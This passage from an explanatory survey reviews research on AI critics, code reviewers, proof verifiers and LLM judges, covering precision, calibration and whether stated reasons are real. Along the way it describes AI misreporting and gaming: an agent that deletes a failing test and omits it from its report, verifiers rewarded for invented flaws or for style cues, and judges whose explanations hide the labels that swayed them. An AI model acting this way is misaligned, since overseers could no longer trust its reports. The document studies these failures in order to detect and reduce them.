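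In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly non-code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic had found real flaws that people had overlooked, although most of its objections did not lead to a much lower rating.

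Planted bugs are imperfect training data because people and models make different mistakes. CriticGPT learned to ignore some kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On difficult competition problems, an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors tell a working program from a faulty one.

### How newer code reviewers set the balance

When OpenAI built a reviewer for everyday use, it gave precision priority over recall. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

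$$pS-V-(1-p)F,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves if it is, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the damage done by a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes a programmer 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a serious bug that would have wasted an hour is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would have wasted 20 minutes, the comment needs a 50% chance. A comment about a flaw that would have taken up only 5 minutes is never worth making, even if it is certain to be correct. Requiring the same precision of every comment would therefore be wasteful. OpenAI lets users instruct the reviewer to report only critical problems or as many as it can find.

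Giving a critic more information can improve both its precision and its recall. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with access to the whole code base and permission to run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from the reviewer with more access. This is only a rough measure of precision, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

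Another approach is to generate many complaints and then filter them. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents searches for bugs, checks them to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may not mark every false finding they see. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, which makes it much slower and more expensive than a judge's verdict.

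Without a filter for false comments, an automated reviewer can overwhelm programmers. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that the ordinary Claude Code agent, in the configuration that produced the most comments, wrote 4,580 of them on 200 pull requests, with a recall of 28.9% and a precision of 7.23%. OpenCodeReview's own system uses a separate module to remove comments that the code change directly contradicts. Its best configuration had a recall of 20.0% and a precision of 33.9%.

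A reviewer with high precision can also miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on the pull requests that had introduced 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects. AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the bugs. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third. All four models tested improved on both measures when they criticised and revised their own reviews. The judges usually agreed on which reviewer was better but not on how good it was, so the absolute percentages are less reliable than the comparisons.

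When few programs are faulty, false alarms can make up a large share of a reviewer's objections, as they can when misbehaviour is rare. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six reviewers on short functions. If 10% of programs were faulty, 34.7% of rejections would concern correct code, compared with 12.1% if 30% were faulty. Both figures imply that the reviewers were only about 6% as likely to reject a correct program as a faulty one. They raised fewer false alarms when asked only for a verdict than when also asked to explain the fault and propose a fix. This is a particular problem for critics, because asking a model for criticism may itself encourage it to find something to criticise. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often rejected correct code, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

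Having more models check a reported flaw does not always reveal whether it is real. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a reported vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been told to look for reasons to reject it. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a second model checks the criticism

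Mathematical proofs rarely allow such a test, so training has to reward true criticism in some other way. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs in the same way, and the verifier at first earned the reward

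$$R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the verifier's score, and $s$ is the mathematician's.

This reward does not depend on whether the reported problems exist. Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because its third line divides by zero. A verifier that scores it 0 but objects to the valid fifth line earns the full reward of 1, while one that identifies the division by zero but scores the proof 0.5 earns only half as much. Training would therefore favour the verifier that invented a problem.

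Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses as well. They used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became a third factor in the reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

If the meta-verifier works correctly, the invented problem in the fifth line now earns 0, because the reward for the correct score is multiplied by zero. The analysis that found the division by zero can still earn 0.5.

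With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on a separate set of proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured this improvement. The verifier may have learned to report real problems, or it may have partly learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians could settle this by grading analyses from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

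The team also trained the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs honestly. It had tended to rate them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment, so the highest reward still required a correct proof. A worthless proof could earn 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately described its faults, but earned nothing if the self-assessment rated it perfect.

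### Replacing the human labels

As the proofs improved, mathematicians needed more time to find the remaining errors. Shao and colleagues first gave them the verifier's analyses as an aid, and then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes $m$ assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
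3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the proof is labelled 1. In all other cases, the team discards it or sends it to a mathematician.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgement. The procedure relies on the idea that confirming a reported error is easier than finding it.

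Suppose a proof has one fatal error, each analysis has a 30% chance of finding it, and the meta-verifier always recognises a real error. With eight analyses and $k=2$, the procedure labels the proof correctly about 74% of the time. In another 20% of cases, only one analysis finds the error, and the proof is discarded or goes to a mathematician. In the remaining 6%, none finds it, and the procedure labels the flawed proof as perfect. More analyses would make this mistake much rarer, unless the verifier cannot recognise that type of error at all.

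The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results are independent evidence that the system can select correct proofs. They are only indirect evidence that the flaws it reports in incorrect proofs are real.

### Why proofs may be an easy case

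A written proof contains nearly everything a critic needs to check it, whereas the billing agent's report omits the deletion, which appears only in the log. Mathematicians also largely agree on what makes a step valid, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a report is misleading. An objection to a proof usually concerns a particular step, so a second model has a narrow question to answer. An objection that an agent "seems to be hiding something" would be much harder to confirm.

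Programs can check some mathematics. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof both in ordinary language and for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. If Lean rejected a step, a second model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the formal notation. This produced 152,000 labelled steps without human labelling. A small verifier trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2% before training. Four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1, achieved 71.7–80.3%.

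Many of the labelled flaws were still not real. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 rejected steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error and judged 13 of the 30 in each group to be sound. Most of these were correct steps that Lean had rejected for formal reasons and the second model had misclassified. A critic of honesty or harm has no mechanical checker like Lean, so its labels are likely to be noisier than these.

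### Later results on proof verifiers

The best verifiers still make many mistakes on advanced proofs. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 proofs that experts had annotated in detail. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that adequately matched the experts'. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions or harmless differences in notation as serious errors. Claude Opus 4.8 erred in the other direction, accepting 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

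The same study supports DeepSeek's decision to reward true criticism as well as correct scores. Kong and colleagues rewarded one verifier only for correct verdicts and another for how well its whole analysis matched the experts'. In a separate test, the second verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, against 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, but experts had labelled them, which avoids much of the circularity in DeepSeek's result. The model that graded the analyses also compared them with the experts' annotations, and its grades matched those of human graders 96.7% of the time.

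A verifier can also improve its results without getting better at mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a proof verifier. Training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 22.9% to 54.0%. But on problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier had mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications. They also found that a crude rule scored 65% on a popular test of proof verifiers, ahead of GPT-4.1. The rule rejected every proof for a problem about triangles and accepted any other proof only if it contained a row of three hyphens, which OpenAI's stronger models often used as a divider.

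*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement among several models with human audits to label its training proofs. The audits matter because models can agree on a mistake, as they did with NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 IMO, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The system, modelled on DeepSeek's, accepted a proof only if all 16 of its verifiers' judgments gave full marks. It won a gold medal with 30 of 42 points. Its verifiers had estimated about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit to two solutions that the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a shared blind spot.

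### What calibration means

Critics will continue to make some false claims, but a reader can allow for them if the critic's confidence is informative. A critic is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{claim is true}\mid\text{stated confidence}=c)=c.$$

Researchers often measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They group claims by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share of true claims in each group, and average the differences:

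$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{share true}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a critic makes ten claims with 90% confidence, of which eight are true, and ten with 60% confidence, of which four are true. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 and 20 percentage points, so its calibration error is 0.15.

A second critic makes the same 20 claims but gives each one a confidence of 60%. Since 12 of the 20 are true, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores don't help the reader decide which claims to check first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar example to show that calibration does not guarantee that a model can separate right from wrong.

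The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average of $(c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A false claim made with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total, and a true one adds 0.01. The first critic scores 0.225 and the second 0.24, so by this measure the first is slightly better, despite its overconfidence.

Overconfidence also leads a code reviewer to make comments that are not worth the programmer's time. In the earlier example, a comment about a 20-minute bug needed a 50% chance of being correct. If the reviewer puts the chance at 69%, the comment appears to save 5.7 minutes on average, but if such comments are right only 46% of the time, each one wastes an average of 1.2 minutes.

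### How well calibrated judges are

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared an LLM judge's stated probability that the first of two responses was better with how often it was. In the group where the stated probability averaged 69%, the first response was better 46% of the time. In the group averaging 88%, it was better 76% of the time. The average error across groups was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for probabilities taken from the model's own word predictions.

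Most of these measurements concern a judge's confidence in its verdict, not a critic's confidence in each claim, and the results vary widely between models and tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on answering questions rather than judging, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language-model judges. When GPT-6 Astra was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on only 3.5% of pairs from RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary requests, and 2.0% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench. But it was confident so often that these verdicts still accounted for 41% of its errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% and 68%. A supervisor who checked only the uncertain verdicts would miss all of these errors.

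Some apparent overconfidence comes from mistakes in the answer key. Li and colleagues had a person review answers from HaluEval, a test of whether answers contain made-up information. GPT-6 and JEV, a much cheaper judge, both disagreed with the labels on 26 of the reviewed answers, and the evidence did not support 24 of those labels.

The judges' confidence was least informative when they had nothing to check a response against. On 200 general responses without source documents, three judges agreed with human labels of made-up content only 53.5–56.0% of the time, although their confidence averaged 91–96%. JEV's confidence predicted its own errors no better than chance. When judges had the source document for a summary, they agreed with the labels about 69% of the time. The two sets of texts also differed in other ways, but critics that assess an agent's report without its log may be similarly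 unreliable.

Developers often try to correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each verdict by a number fitted to labelled examples. Li and colleagues fitted this number for JEV separately on three tests and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. With two possible verdicts, these would change a stated confidence of 90% to 97%, 74% and 62% respectively. On new examples from the same tests, the correction improved JEV's probabilities for HaluEval but made them worse for RewardBench and JudgeBench. A correction fitted to ordinary chat could therefore be badly wrong for agents' reports.

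Confidence based on checks may be more reliable than confidence that a model states. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a verifier that checks individual claims in an answer and uses the share that pass as its confidence in the answer. On 958 answers, its calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the confidence stated by the models that wrote them. A critic of the billing report could likewise base its confidence on whether the log confirms each of its claims, though the log would not help with claims about what the agent intended.

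## Whether the critic's reasons are the right ones and the real ones

Even when every claim in a critique is true, its reasons may not justify its verdict, or may not be the ones that produced it. Researchers judge whether reasons justify a verdict by comparing them with an expert's reasons or by checking the argument itself. To find out whether the reasons produced the verdict, they have to change something and see whether the verdict changes. Most of the evidence comes from judges and generative reward models that choose between two responses to ordinary requests, so it concerns general quality more than honesty or harm.

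### Comparing a judge's reasons with an expert's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced a measure called rationale consistency. The team used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired responses to general, coding, scientific and multilingual requests, in which experts stated which response they preferred and why. The measurement works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits an expert's explanation into separate points. It keeps concrete observations and drops general remarks. The team used only comparisons with three to seven points.
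2. The judge under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict.
3. Another model rates how well each reason matches each of the expert's points, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a single vague sentence cannot match several.
4. A program finds the set of matches with the highest total and divides this total by the number of expert points.

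If $S_k$ is the highest total for comparison $k$, $H_k$ the expert's list of points and $N$ the number of comparisons, the judge's score is

$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}.$$

One request asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. The expert preferred response B and made four points. Response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 scored 75% because it made three of the four points, missing only the hashtags. o3-mini scored zero because it made none of them. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and credited B for a heading that included "Under 100 Characters" without checking the character count.

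Across the whole test, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second expert would do, since two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. The score is also limited when five reasons are compared with a list of seven points, because they cannot cover the whole list. The ranking of the models is more dependable. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching, and the ranking correlated at 0.85 with one from 207 creative-writing comparisons, for which other annotators wrote the reasons.

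### What training on verdicts alone does to the reasons

The Qwen team calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that other researchers use for a model that hides its aims. Training that rewards only the verdict can explain the result without hidden aims, because the reasons do not affect the reward.

When the Qwen team trained a judge this way, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. To prevent this, the team multiplied two scores:

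$$R=R_{\text{rationale}}\times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ depends on how many of the expert's points the judge matches and how early in its list the matches come. If the expert made four points, a judge whose first and third reasons match two of them scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its third and fourth reasons match instead, it scores (1/3 + 2/4)/4 = 0.21. If the verdict is wrong, the total reward is 0 in both cases. DeepSeek's reward for proof verifiers works on the same principle. The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

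A 30-billion-parameter judge trained with the combined reward was more accurate than one trained on verdicts alone. It scored 82.0% instead of 75.7% on JudgeBench, and 87.1% instead of 84.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content despite differences in style. A learner trained with this judge also improved more, scoring 69.1% instead of 62.0% on creative writing. It scored 21.2% instead of 19.1% on difficult general requests, but that difference could be due to chance.

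The improvement in the judge's reasons did not transfer well to creative writing. Rationale consistency rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but on creative writing it rose only from 23.9% before any training to 25.3%. The judge may have partly learned which points HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found a similar decline. Their judge chooses several criteria, compares two responses on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Training it only on overall verdicts raised its overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria, measured against human reviews, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

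The remedy uses a second model that is given one criterion at a time and is never shown the judge's overall verdict. The judge earns a reward for each criterion on which the two models' verdicts match. If it prefers response A overall and simply marks A as better on every criterion, it loses the reward wherever the second model's verdict differs. With this check and some guidance on choosing criteria, accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8% and overall accuracy to 76.7%.

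Rewarding a judge for matching the reasons in a reference also gives it an incentive to list dozens of differences, since some may match. Chen and colleagues' RightDiff therefore counts only as many of the judge's claims as the reference has points, starting from the top of the judge's list.

### Spurious correctness and its effect on the learner

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask only whether a rationale identifies the main reason given in a reference rationale. In their example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic response to the clinical one, but says it does so because the response has a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as

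$$\text{spurious rate}=\frac{\text{right verdicts whose rationale misses the main reason}}{\text{all right verdicts}}.$$

Two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, chose the right response in 74.7% and 74.1% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, but their spurious rates, the share of those correct choices made for the wrong reasons, were 59.0% and 40.0%. In 1,000 comparisons, RRM-32B would be right for the right reasons about 306 times and Qwen3-14B about 445 times.

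Lai and colleagues then trained the same learner, Qwen3-8B, once with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The learner's average score on tests of mathematics, science, code and general requests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but the learner's performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

They conclude that high spurious rates drive such failures, but a comparison of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, cannot establish this because the models differ in other ways. Size is an unlikely explanation, since RRM-32B was the larger model and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger reward models produced better learners on writing tasks. But the two models were also trained differently, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the learner.

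In a better test from the same paper, Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models as judges, either on verdicts alone or with R-Align, which rewards a judge only if its verdict is right and its rationale identifies the main reason. They kept the other training settings the same and used each judge to train a learner.

| Reward model | Right verdicts | Spurious rate | Learner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
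| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts alone | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts alone | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone raised its spurious rate by seven points, yet the learner did slightly better, which is not what we would expect if the spurious rate determined how well the learner did. R-Align produced the best learner at both sizes, which is good evidence that the method works. The lower spurious rate may not be the reason, though, because R-Align also made the judges a little more accurate on HelpSteer3.

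Lai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the learner's results and the share of comparisons a judge gets right for the right reason, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. RRM-32B accounts for most of this difference. Among the six reward models in the table, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81, respectively. The quality of a judge's reasons may well predict something its accuracy does not, but six models are too few to show how much.

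The spurious rates also depend heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and checked every other rationale against them. It also had the lowest spurious rate, with 5.6% on HelpSteer3 compared with 11.7% for the next best model, GPT-5 with reasoning. Gemini based its HelpSteer3 references on human reviews, but for the other two benchmarks it received only the preferred response and an instruction to explain why it was better, so those references were justifications after the fact. Human annotators repeated Gemini's check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales and mostly agreed with it, but they too compared the rationales with Gemini's reference.

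The leading models look much better by R-Align's measure than by rationale consistency, although both studies use HelpSteer3. A rationale passes R-Align's check if it identifies the main reason, but it must cover every point on the expert's list to get a full score for rationale consistency.

### Checking the argument itself

A rationale can be sound without resembling the expert's, and it can mention the expert's points without supporting them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score rationales without any reference explanation. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to break a rationale into separate claims and gives it three scores:

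- **Soundness.** The evidence must support each claim, and each conclusion must follow from the claims before it. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage.** The rationale should address the important differences between the responses. A separate model lists these differences without seeing the rationale or its verdict.
- **Decision support.** The verified claims should be enough to justify the verdict.

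DeCert scores decision support by counting every criterion the rationale doesn't address against the preferred response. For code, it gives correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a critic prefers response A, but its rationale shows only that A is more correct. Response B might be better on the other three criteria, so the worst-case margin for A is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. This gives a score of 0.40 on DeCert's scale from 0 to 1. If the rationale also shows that A follows the instructions better, the margin becomes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score rises to 0.65.

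The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. For training, Sun and colleagues sample eight judgments of each comparison. If all eight reach the right verdict, the verdicts alone provide no training signal, but DeCert can still train the judge to prefer the best-argued judgment to the worst.

Qwen3-8B reached 76.2% accuracy on RM-Bench when trained with DeCert, compared with 73.5% when trained only on verdicts from the same source data. On JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders of the two responses, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.0%. DeCert also brought a judge's reasons closer to human ones, raising their score from 0.21 to 0.26 on a measure like the Qwen team's, although the training used no human explanations. DeCert relies on language models to extract claims and list the important differences,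 so their mistakes can affect its scores.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep human critiques but need them for only a fifth of the data. Of their 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 come with a human critique. One model learns from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of any new pair should make. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is

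$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique with two points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had left out the incorrect point, it would have scored 4/6, or 0.67, so making a false statement about a point lowers the score more than omitting the point. But the formula covers only the listed points, so it doesn't penalize an invented flaw that concerns none of them. The critique's score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right.

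Li and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with and without the reward for matching points. Among critiques that reached the right verdict, GPT-5.5 rated 17.1% as unreliable with the reward and 25.8% without it.

Li and colleagues also tested the Qwen team's combined reward. Gemma 3 12B trained with it averaged 66.6% on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 67.4% from training on verdicts alone, while EnGRICH reached 70.3%. The test put the Qwen team's method at a disadvantage, because it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, while verdict-only training used all 60,000. But it does show how much training data a method can lose when it needs an expert's reasons for every example.

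### Why the right reason may not be the real one

These methods mostly examine the text of a rationale, which cannot show how the judge reached its verdict. The judge that cited a bulleted list as its reason for preferring the sympathetic response may have described its choice accurately, but R-Align would still count that rationale as spurious. Training could teach the judge to cite sympathy while it continued to choose by the bullets, which would lower its spurious rate without changing how it chooses. The gains in accuracy suggest that training improved the choices as well as the explanations, but agreement with an expert cannot rule out that the judge is still choosing for reasons it doesn't state.

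Sun and colleagues tested how far rationales depend on the evidence they cite. In 1,000 pairs, they edited one response to change an important difference, then checked whether the new rationale changed to match. DeCert raised the share of rationales that reflected the edit from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. A judge could still update its rationale but base its verdict on something else, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that the rationales reflect the model's decision process.

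A developer could test the billing critic by pairing the same report with a log in which the agent kept the partial-refund test instead of deleting it, and the test passed. If the critic still rejected the report with equal confidence, the deletion probably hadn't caused its original verdict. The developer could also keep the original log and rewrite the report in a more modest tone without changing its claims. If the critic then approved the report, it would have been reacting to the tone.

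### Changing the label but not the text

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran experiments of the second kind, which leave the evidence alone and change something irrelevant. They call a judge cue-invariant if an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming a text's source, affects neither its verdict nor its explanation. If $X$ stands for the texts, $C$ for the cue, $r$ for the verdict and $e$ for the explanation, the two conditions are

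$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X].$$

Here $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how often it praises a summary's fluency. A judge that keeps its verdict but changes its explanation to fit the label meets the first condition but fails the second.

Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, acted as judges and compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, and two people who reviewed 100 pairs rated more than 90 as ties. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with labels, with the labels swapped, or with meaningless badges. The labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences. Tapwal and colleagues call these the true labels, although the second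 label was false in the paraphrase tests. The table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1.

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

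Without labels, the judges split almost evenly. Adding labels shifted their choices by 29 to 49 percentage points, so they clearly failed the first condition. It is less clear whether they were following the meaning of the labels. If they were, swapping the labels should have reversed their choices, but Mistral and Zephyr preferred summary 1 every time with both the original and the swapped labels. The paper's breakdown of the swapped-label results also shows movement in the opposite direction from these counts, so that part of the experiment provides little evidence either way.

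The evidence on explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues measured how much an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same, on a scale where 0 means identical. The averages were between 0.75 and 0.81. Texts with no similarity would score 0.5, so averages this high are hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict.

Their remedy is to make the judge write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, before it scores anything. The judge cannot change these notes afterwards. It scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. With this procedure, the labels shifted the choice towards summary 1 by at most one percentage point. When the judge was asked to consider the same four criteria without committing to notes first, the labels shifted its choices by 55 to 71 points, more than with no criteria at all.

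Most of the remedy's success came from ties. Judges that fixed their evidence declared a tie in 82–94% of unlabelled comparisons, whereas judges with the plain prompt never did. A tie was usually the right answer for these paraphrases. But a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly cue-invariant but useless, so the procedure needs the same test on pairs in which one text is clearly better. Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

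Other experiments give clearer evidence that judges leave such influences out of their explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to responses and measured how often verdicts shifted and how often the justifications mentioned the labels. The judges favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over old (1950), and responses labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the sources in the same order, though its verdicts shifted less. The justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures and treats a judge as unfaithful when its verdicts shift often but its explanations rarely acknowledge the influence.

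Judges that examine an agent's work step by step can also be swayed by suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a note asserting a fault shifted verdicts far more than a note asking the judge to check for one. The effect was larger when the note was attributed to an expert, and when it used "definitely" instead of "might". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a meaningless note of equal length. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. A critic that reads an earlier reviewer's objection to the billing report could therefore repeat it too readily, and might not mention the earlier review in its critique.

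### Whether an omitted influence makes reasoning unfaithful

Researchers disagree about what such an omission proves. The dispute began over the step-by-step reasoning that models write when answering questions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The models often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning, and Chen's group counted that reasoning as unfaithful.

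Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought judged unfaithful may only be incomplete, because any short explanation of a complicated computation leaves things out. They repeated the experiment with three small models and three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a label hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. At least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful by the usual test. They then applied other tests to the same reasoning.

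One test replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. Another test made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For some models, this changed the answer in more than half of the cases where the test applied.

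Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the other two hints, further attempts made little difference. Gemma's result is consistent with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt, which would produce at least one mention in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. At that rate, a supervisor who reads a single critique would still miss the influence in most cases.

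Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and $p$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The two effects are

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)].$$

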